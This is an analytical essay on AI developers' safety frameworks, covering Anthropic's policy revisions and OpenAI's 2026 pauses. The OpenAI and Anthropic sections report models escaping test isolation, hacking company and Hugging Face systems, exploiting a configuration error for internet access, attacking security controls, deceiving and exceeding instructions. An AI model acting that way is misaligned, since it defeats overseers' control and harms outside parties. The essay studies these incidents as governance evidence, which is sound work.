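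Readers objected strongly to the word "lying". One pointed out that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. Another asked whether most safety researchers held the belief that Leahy and Gabe attributed to them. The charge of silence also soon became outdated, because that same month Christiano wrote that a durable, global and enforced pause, including on hardware, would reduce risk more than frameworks would, and Karnofsky published his preference for a pause.

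The charge about Amodei's framing is harder to dismiss, but it does not establish that the framework increased racing. Companies without frameworks also race, and they too can call a moratorium extreme. Better evidence of harm would be that an investor, partner or government supported a developer because of its framework and would otherwise have held back. Evidence against harm would be that a developer used its framework to argue for limits on itself as well as its rivals.

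### Promises that people relied on

People may also join or support a company because of promises it later drops. After the 2026 rewrite, Habryka reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on the pause commitment.

Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who acted on it. The example he had mostly seen was a 2023 comment by Hubinger, who denied that it showed a broken promise. Hubinger said he had been answering a claim that the policy named no conditions for a pause, when it plainly did name some. Habryka replied by comparing this to a website that tells a worried user it has committed never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later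 and shares them. The website described its policy accurately at the time, but the user had wanted to know what would happen to the messages.

Both views are partly right. The text always allowed revision, so a careful reader could have discounted the promise. But an employee who tells an outsider to hold the company to its thresholds encourages the outsider to rely on them. Job offers, resignation letters or grant decisions that cite the pause commitment would show how much people relied on it. If most staff had expected the commitment to change, that would be evidence against this kind of harm.

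Habryka also thought the effort had drawn people away from better work. He first estimated that about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding had gone into conditional commitments and the tests to support them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, replied that only two or three of its employees had come from full-time technical safety jobs, and others noted that such tests have uses apart from frameworks. Habryka later accepted that he had overstated the proportions, and guessed that the policy had driven 15 to 20 percent of the work at Anthropic.

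### What Campos proposed, and what developers adopted

Campos wanted the frameworks revised rather than abandoned. He credited METR with useful benchmarks, threat models and safety margins, and Anthropic with a wide range of protective measures. He wanted both organizations to fit this work into an existing risk management standard for AI, and meanwhile to make the policies less misleading.

He proposed renaming them "voluntary safety commitments". Anthropic has kept its original title through version 3.4, but few others adopted that title. OpenAI called its approach a "risk-informed development policy" before it published the Preparedness Framework, partly because capabilities can grow without an increase in scale. METR now calls them all "frontier AI safety policies", which no longer suggests that scaling is responsible but does not indicate that the commitments are voluntary.

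Campos also wanted each policy to open with a warning that its measures were unilateral, that nobody could show they were sufficient, and that governments should not copy them. A second document would set out what would be sufficient. Anthropic's current policy comes close to this by including recommendations for the whole industry. Karnofsky described these as rules he would want governments to enforce if the political will existed. He also agreed that society "can't leave this up to the companies", although one reader complained that he had buried the sentence two-thirds of the way through a long post.

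Another suggestion was that a company promise to adopt the sufficient measures if every other large developer did the same, with reliable enforcement and an exemption from competition law. Anthropic's policy now has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, but Karnofsky described it as a signal of the company's intentions rather than a serious attempt to solve the coordination problem.

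Developers have moved more slowly on risk management. SaferAI, the organisation Campos founded, has since scored their frameworks against risk management principles. In 2023 he had suggested a direct test of whether Anthropic's safeguards matched the danger. An independent body would choose a panel of forecasters, AI experts and risk managers, who would estimate the yearly chance that China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia or Iran would steal an ASL-3 model, and the possible consequences. They would also estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident before the ASL-4 tests gave warning. The panel would publish its methods and most of its results. The external reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are the nearest equivalent so far, but the company chooses the reviewers and has committed to the reviews only for models at a very high level of capability.

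## The case for public reporting in place of fixed promises

Karnofsky now agrees with the critics that Anthropic's early promises had serious design flaws, but he wants to replace the promises and keep the framework. In his view, a developer should maintain the protections it already has, publish goals it can realistically reach, and report regularly on how dangerous its models are. It should not promise specific protections years ahead for models that nobody has built, or promise to stop if it lacks them. He was defending his own work when he made this case in February 2026, as Anthropic released version 3.0 of its RSP. He had pushed for the change for about a year and led the drafting.

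### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause. Anthropic dropped the commitment from the next version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), explaining that the overall risk depends on what all developers do. It argued that if it paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

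The new policy has four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep the risk low.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
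| Significantly help expert teams to make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; identify the most worrying threats and advise policymakers on them | The same kind of argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security at about level SL4 |
| Carry out sabotage, for instance inside an AI company, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that the models will not do this |
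| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Ambitious security research, central records of AI development, alignment tests, stronger internal attacks on its own safeguards, published reports | A strong argument that covers states, company insiders and the models themselves, probably with SL4 security |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on basic weapons and sabotage, but makes no such prediction about the more destructive weapons or automated research.

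The clearest retreat is on security. RAND, a research organisation, uses the name SL4 for security that could stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to list SL4 as a future requirement for itself and now only recommends it to the industry. Anthropic also removed a lower threshold for automated AI research. Under that threshold, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had promised to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It kept a higher threshold, for a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation.

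Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in use. These ASL-3 protections include filters that screen conversations for help with weapons, controls on who may bypass the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security measures for the model weights. The company also kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it has followed its procedures.

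Two kinds of public document replace the old promises. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, mostly with target dates. Anthropic describes these goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and says it will openly grade its progress towards them. The Risk Report, published every three to six months, covers Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that could pose significant extra risk. In it, the company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, say whether it thinks a model has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify continuing. The company must also admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it believes they add little to the risk from other developers.

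### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky began with a success, the ASL-3 standard, which required models to resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. Many departments had to cooperate to meet it. Engineers had to build filters into the company's products and keep their running costs low, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and outside partners had to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the RSP. In his account, the threat of a pause contributed little, and anyone who endangered the goal met resistance because everyone knew the leadership had publicly declared it.

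Karnofsky concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He wrote that a runner finishes a five-kilometre race faster when trying for a personal record than when trying for a world record. The security half of ASL-3 had worked less well, partly because staff disagreed about what it required. Some thought it required protection against sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, a goal Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not, which left a goal he considered achievable but not very ambitious. Anthropic settled the matter in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, by excluding such insiders, reasoning that the threats in question did not call for protection against them. That may be correct, but it also means the company met a demanding standard partly by narrowing it.

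The requirements for the level after ASL-3 were much harder to meet. Anthropic had based them on what would make the risk low, without considering what anyone could build in time. Karnofsky saw the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappear. Staff could pursue long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

Second, he expected people to write more honestly about risk when their conclusions did not trigger drastic consequences. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company and, in his view, do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to avoid that finding, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements.

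This is valuable testimony from someone inside the process, but it supports more than one remedy. The pressure arises because the same company judges the model and faces the consequences of an unwelcome verdict. Anthropic made those consequences less severe. It could instead have kept them and let someone else judge the model. Karnofsky thought outside review might have a very large effect, but he called it experimental and was not yet sure which organisations were independent and expert enough to do it.

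The third argument is about what he calls the "grey zone". In 2023 he imagined a single threshold that models would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing much risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. This did not happen in biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Nine months of further work after Anthropic activated ASL-3 did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time a long laboratory study ended.

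Suppose people would accept a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000, and the evidence is consistent with anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Nobody can then show whether the risk is acceptable. Under the risk management rules that Campos favours, an AI company in this position must stop, because it hasn't shown that its risk is acceptable. Karnofsky expects a company that stopped alone would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose ending it.

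Karnofsky may be right about the politics, though he gave no example of a company that had tried it. But the difficulty of convincing others doesn't change how dangerous the models are. If the true risk in the example is 1 in 100, it stays at 1 in 100 while the company waits for better evidence. Karnofsky accepts that one company could be right to pause in some circumstances, and he has written a private document about them, but he doubts that anyone could specify them well enough in advance to make a promise.

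Karnofsky had two objections to keeping Anthropic's old text until the company had to break it. Staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, one based on what they could achieve and the other on what would make the risk low. And if the company dropped its requirements at the last moment, other developers would learn that such commitments last only until they become inconvenient. Critics thought other developers had already learned this from the February revision.

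### The dispute over broken promises

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, published a long criticism, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in April 2026. He was glad that Anthropic had announced the change before having to act on it. He still thought the company had broken important promises that people had relied on, and had made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another in future.

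Mowshowitz did not want Anthropic to pause simply because it had once said it would, and he thought almost nobody did. Habryka agreed. He thought the old policy was obviously unworkable given what Anthropic was trying to do, and that the company was right to abandon it. But he also thought Anthropic should never have published the policy and that people should hold it accountable for breaking its word, which means it could lose some credibility even if the revision was correct.

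Part of the anger arose because many people had earlier believed that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Ruben Bloom, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that Anthropic employees had told him so in 2022 to justify working there. When the company did move to the frontier, supporters pointed to the RSP as the reason not to worry. Anthropic may never have formally promised to stay behind its rivals, but Mowshowitz thought it should have known what people believed and corrected them.

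Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made any kind of U-turn, but Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that the first policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He also said that the early versions of the policy were full of ambiguities, that no version had made clear what a "commitment" was, and that drafts close to the new policy had circulated among staff for at least three months before its release.

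Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies risks from AI, accused Anthropic and its staff of using the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He doubted the charge about regulation, saying the policy was meant to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them. Judging by Thomas's concessions, Anthropic gained trust from an impression it failed to correct, but how much it gained is much less clear.

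Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is bad, but he also relies on embarrassment to make the Roadmap work. Mowshowitz argued that people's anger over a broken commitment was what had enforced it. If the public treats revisions as routine, a company has less reason to be embarrassed when it revises a goal it was going to miss. Karnofsky does want some friction over revisions, though less than there was this time, and he has not said how much would be enough.

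### The new policy on its merits

Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance organisation GovAI, had a "rather negative" first reaction, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment. They thought this made the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. If a company broke a promise to pause, it would face heavy public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and if it actually paused, it would send a credible warning. Neither effect is likely if the company instead calls the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justifies going ahead.

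Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic's new policy after studying the details. They had never thought a pause likely, and the old policy had always let Anthropic relax its safeguards if rivals went ahead without similar ones. They thought a company in this position could keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

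They also valued the reporting on internal models, because models can be dangerous before they are released publicly. They found that no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. The old policy set broad standards for the higher levels without showing how Anthropic would meet them, so a list of near-term goals made its progress easier to judge.

But Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and mostly decides what to redact. Williams and Freund wanted Anthropic to make promises that were easy to keep and fully within its control, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. They also thought that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for laws to solve it. They concluded that whether the revision does more good than harm depends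 on how Anthropic carries it out and on whether other companies copy the reports or only the weaker commitments.

Mowshowitz was harsher in a second post. He objected that nothing in the policy has to happen before a release, and that Anthropic judges the strength of its own safety argument, because a company can always persuade itself if the matter is important enough. He also thought the plan for automated research missed the main danger, which is AI systems improving themselves faster than people can understand them. Better security and monitoring can stop thieves and catch misbehaviour, but they don't prepare anyone for that.

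Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without thresholds that trigger a halt, danger could rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares companies' safety practices, credits Anthropic with industry-leading transparency but finds that frameworks in general have "weak teeth". Its first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse part of version 3.0.

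### Whether goals without penalties move a company

The Roadmap has now run for long enough to allow a first test. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its goals, and it preserves the original wording and dates in *Previous goals*. These are the results up to 19 October 2026:

| Goal | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
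| Study how long to keep customers' data for safety purposes | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal |
| Plan a research environment under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then broadly achieved, with little work on physical security |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Met by 8 July |
| Build a prototype that checks which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
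| Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour follow its constitution, the document describing how it should behave | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |
| Find jailbreaks internally at least as well as outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Achieved on 6 October 2026 |

The best evidence for this approach is the jailbreak goal. Anthropic had only moderate confidence of success because the task was a research problem. It built an automated system and compared it with the best human submissions in 24 contests against its biological weapons filters. The system won 23 and tied one, and it took one or two days, while the bounty programmes had taken weeks or months. Anthropic finished almost three months early, although it had promised no pause and faced no fine.

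The constitution goal weakens the case for replacing fixed promises with public reporting. Anthropic did not test its alignment arguments as thoroughly as it had intended. It also stopped routinely running a new check on its training data, which was sensible because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. But retiring the goal left the Roadmap with no dated goal for alignment, the area where the worst outcomes are easiest to imagine. Anthropic retired it even though it thought AI might automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

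We can't tell from this what Anthropic would have done without a Roadmap, since it wanted better jailbreak detection anyway. It also chose the goals and judged the results itself. The log does show that a public goal can accompany real work, and that the company will record a delay or a partial failure. But no goal on the list required Anthropic to hold back a profitable model, so the log isn't evidence that a public goal can make a company give up something it badly wants.

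There is also some evidence on whether lighter consequences make a company more candid. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the 11-month lapse in its August Risk Report and downgraded the verdict it had given in February. The reporting brought an embarrassing failure to light, but it also showed that Anthropic had not fully maintained a protection it had promised to keep, and that its first report had been too favourable. In the August report, the company also raised its estimate of the risk that models might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents, including cyberattacks its models had carried out during internal tests, according to *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (SC Media, 2026).

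A more direct test came in November, when Anthropic stated in a filing for its public share sale that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Karnofsky had feared that staff would feel pressure to deny this kind of finding. Version 3.0 had removed the pause that such a finding once implied, and Anthropic declared the threshold met before it was sure that any existing model had reached it.

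This fits his prediction, but other things could explain it. A company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose important facts. METR had also published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) five days earlier. METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic may therefore have been late, even though it had less to lose.

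Public reporting also has a limit that changing incentives can't remove. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private evidence and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

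### Where the three positions part

Early advocates of these frameworks, such as Christiano and Hubinger, expected a company to build protections sooner if it would otherwise have to stop. Campos and other critics expect companies to rewrite any requirement that becomes expensive, leaving the public with little more than reassurance. Karnofsky thinks declared goals change what staff do if the goals are achievable. If a company lost sales or time by building a protection it would not have built without its framework, that would be evidence against the critics' view.

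Christiano and Karnofsky have differed on how reliable thresholds are. Christiano expected Anthropic's tests to give warning in time, while Karnofsky now expects years of ambiguous results. Karnofsky thinks companies should describe the uncertainty and carry on with the best protections they can manage, whereas Campos thinks they should stop.

Karnofsky believes that a careful company that pauses alone mostly helps less careful ones. His critics answer, as Campos did in 2023, that every company can use this excuse. The two sides disagree about whether competitors would see a pause as a warning or as an opportunity.

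People who defended the frameworks in 2023 hoped governments would turn companies' conditional promises into binding rules. Hubinger now considers this extremely unlikely and thinks people should put less faith in the original plan. Karnofsky expects lawmakers to require mainly practices that companies already follow without slowing down much, so he wants companies to establish as many of these practices as possible. The critics fear that governments will settle for these practices and never require the ones that would slow development.

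## Whether frameworks have changed what developers do

Nobody can observe what Anthropic or OpenAI would have done without its framework. Comparing developers that have frameworks with developers that don't does not solve this problem, because a company that worries about catastrophe is more likely both to publish a framework and to protect its models even without one. Comparing one company before and after it published a framework doesn't solve it either, because models became much more capable between 2023 and 2026 and developers would probably have added protections anyway.

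The remaining evidence is less direct. Employees can explain why they did something, and dated documents can support or undermine their accounts. A decision is better evidence if the framework had already called for it and the company lost time or money by making it. In other industries, economists have compared members of voluntary safety programmes with similar firms that stayed out, but a dozen very different AI developers are too few for that kind of study.

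### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

The best evidence that a framework changed a developer's conduct comes from May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. California had not yet passed its law on frameworks, so Anthropic could have ignored its framework without breaking that law.

In October 2024, seven months before the activation, Anthropic had published a non-binding plan for these safeguards. It described four layers:

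- Access controls would adjust the protections to the user. A trusted research partner might get looser ones after a background check.
- Filters would read requests and answers in real time, updating their verdict as the model wrote.
- Slower monitoring would look for misuse afterwards, with a cheap model scanning conversations and passing suspicious ones to a stronger model.
- A rapid response procedure would find new jailbreaks and patch them.

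The protections Anthropic later activated follow this plan closely, so the company probably did not build the filters for some other reason and credit its policy afterwards.

The filters also made the model more expensive to run. Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a version of them on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They added about 24 percent to the computing needed to run the model and slightly increased the number of harmless requests that were blocked. A company that cared only about sales would have had some reason to accept weaker filters.

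Karnofsky credits the RSP with the strength of these protections. He says researchers prioritized the filters largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. The Responsible Scaling Officer then took part in decisions across the company that could have weakened the filters.

Karnofsky is defending his own work, but he also volunteers points that weaken his case. He is unsure whether the goal deserved all the effort it received, and he does not count a novice with a chemical or biological weapon among the very worst dangers from AI. Anthropic also had other reasons to build filters, since a mass poisoning traced to its model could have ruined the company. It would probably have built some filters without the RSP, but the policy likely made them stronger and got them finished sooner.

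The policy had a more mixed effect on security. Anthropic hired and built more, and it concentrated on protecting model weights. One of its main measures limited how fast data could leave its systems. Weights are large, so such a limit gives staff time to notice a theft. For example, if a model's weights filled two terabytes and a thief could send out ten gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, the theft would take 200 days.

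Karnofsky considers this limit a reasonable bet, but he worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected Anthropic against a wider range of attacks. He also thinks the company would probably have met the looser reading of its own security standard without the limit. So a framework can change what a company does without clearly making it safer, if it emphasises a measure that isn't the most useful one.

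Publishing the details of its safeguards also discouraged Anthropic from making some changes that would have increased risk. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wrote a report explaining why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky says that when colleagues later wanted to exempt a customer or change a filter, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Publication did not, however, prevent the 11-month lapse in which Anthropic left its biological filters off for contractors' chats.

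In another example, Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the old policy's lower threshold for automated AI research, so the policy did not yet require a detailed case about the dangers of misaligned models. Anthropic admitted that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The uncertain result led to more work on safety, as the early advocates had hoped. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold from its policy.

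### The lapses of Anthropic's first year

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP in October 2024 and found four places where it had not followed the full letter of the policy. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk:

| What went wrong | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
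| It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, which the policy arguably required | Removed the ambiguity |
| Some tests left out basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability | Began to track such gaps systematically |
| The tests in one area were not built to establish the sixfold safety margin | Noted in the new policy that it could not yet predict such margins confidently |

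The three-day delay is the best known of these but matters least. Anthropic said it had used the time to improve the tests. Weak testing is more serious because it can make a dangerous model look safe. One of the missing methods was to let the model try a task several times and count its best attempt, which matters because a terrorist using a chatbot can also try more than once. If a model has a 10 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt, a single attempt will usually miss the ability, but ten independent attempts will reveal it about 65 percent of the time.

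That Anthropic found and disclosed these lapses is modest evidence that the policy affected what it did. A company that treated its framework as publicity would be unlikely to check whether its tests were three days late, and even less likely to tell the public. But Anthropic alone judged how much the lapses mattered, and for two of the four it relaxed the rule. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better process for tracking compliance.

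### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The ASL-3 episode shows that a framework can speed up protections. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is relevant to whether a developer will stop work. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and tried to isolate them from other systems. The models, working as agents that could use software tools, got round these controls. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

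Over the next ten weeks, OpenAI repeatedly held back work, much of it reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access; two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models | To isolate and monitor its research systems better |
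| 7 August | Internal work on Astra, a coming model, that did not meet stricter security rules | It could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity |
| Until 28 August | A large reinforcement learning run | To set stricter safety and security requirements first |
| 1 September | Wide access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities | It now rated Astra Critical |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access |
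| 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception, and a tendency to go beyond its instructions |

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. Staff who received a top-priority alert had to pause the flagged activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

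OpenAI also reported large improvements in its models' behaviour. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the jailbreak attempts in OpenAI's hacking tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another set of tests, the company gave each model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran these simulations itself, but the differences are too large to dismiss as chance.

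### Framework, incident or law

The framework clearly led to the restrictions of 7 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) presents them as a response to the finding that Astra might be Critical. Astra had taken no part in the break-in. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Without this rule, OpenAI could have treated Astra's hacking ability as a problem to solve before launch.

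The break-in explains the two-week pause better, since OpenAI said it stopped this training to strengthen its research systems after the attack. The framework offered little protection because it dealt with models below Critical mainly at release. OpenAI believes the safeguards it was using on released models at the time would have prevented the attack, but it had reduced them for the tests. Constantin reports that the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so was not monitoring it.

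The hold on the large training run had two causes, the break-in and the evidence about Astra, and OpenAI cited both when it explained why it had slowed down. The framework alone might not have led to the hold. When OpenAI's models approached the High level for biology in June 2025, with no comparable incident, the company described stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts, but no pause in training.

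The framework's strictest promise was that OpenAI would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. On 7 August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it let work on the model continue wherever that work met the new security rules. It restarted the large run on 28 August and formally rated Astra Critical four days later, once the new requirements were in place. Because OpenAI chose when to make the formal finding, it never had to apply the full halt to a model it had already rated Critical. The dates are consistent with OpenAI taking precautions before it was sure, but also with it delaying the finding to avoid the halt.

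Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was the most expensive decision on the list, but it is less clear that the framework led OpenAI to do it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, cited the model's high levels of deception and its willingness to exceed instructions without checking back. The framework's capability levels cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, but not deception. The framework is indirectly linked to the decision, because OpenAI had decided that models with Astra's hacking ability needed a very high standard of alignment in case they attacked something on their own. But OpenAI raised its alignment standards after the break-in, so that incident probably mattered more than the framework.

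The effect of legal exposure is harder to separate from that of the framework. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices matched California's new law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that went beyond the law. By August, ignoring its own published rules could have had legal consequences, so its conduct was no longer a clean test of a purely voluntary promise. California didn't sue OpenAI over the escaped agents until November, so the lawsuit can't explain the earlier pauses, although the company may well have expected one.

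OpenAI had other motives too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the company was preparing for an expected share sale and had lost several senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

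Anthropic's conduct that summer suggests that having a framework does not determine whether a company pauses. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally gave them internet access. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models in its own hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Yet in mid-August Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic had removed its pause commitment in February, while OpenAI still had one for Critical models, which fits the view that a framework's wording matters. But the incidents were different, and OpenAI's was much more public.

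The break-in therefore probably accounts for more of OpenAI's slowdown than the framework does. The framework's clearest contribution was to make OpenAI treat Astra as dangerous during development, before the model had done any harm. But the pauses were short. The one in September lasted 11 days, and OpenAI released a successor to the shelved model in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, said that the company's stricter evidence requirements slow releases but let it proceed with more confidence, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

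### The promises to the White House

Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI may not apply to developers less interested in safety. The promises AI companies made to the White House, before most of them had frameworks, provide a broader test. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Their eight promises included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights, sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, marking AI-generated content and reporting publicly on what their systems can do.

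*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) broke each promise into specific criteria and checked for public evidence that each company had met them. Companies got no credit for work they kept secret. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. The companies that signed first generally did better than those that signed later.

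The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The low scores show that the public could not tell whether the companies had kept this promise, which is a serious failing when the promise concerns catastrophic risk. They do not show that the weights were unprotected. Weights are among an AI company's most valuable assets, so it has strong commercial reasons to guard them, and it also has reason not to publish details that could help thieves.

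The high scores also can't show that the promises worked. OpenAI already tested its models and published reports on them before July 2023, and the study scored companies on what they published, so a company that already published a lot would score well. The study had no comparison group of similar companies that had promised nothing. Its most useful result is that scores varied widely among companies that made the same promises. If signing had been enough to make companies do what they promised and provide evidence of it, their scores would have been much closer together.

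### Chemical plants

The American chemical industry provides the missing comparison group. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Four years later the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to commit to codes of conduct on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. Members assessed themselves, and for more than a decade the programme required no outside certification.

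Many chemical companies did not belong to the association, and federal law required both members and non-members to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used these reports to follow several thousand plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. They found no evidence that Responsible Care had made its members improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

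King and Lenox attributed this to opportunism. A company that joined could benefit from the programme's reputation whether or not it did what the programme required, and the association had no effective way to punish companies that didn't. Their study also shows why a programme shouldn't be judged by its members' progress alone. Emissions were falling across the industry, so members could point to real reductions that would have happened anyway.

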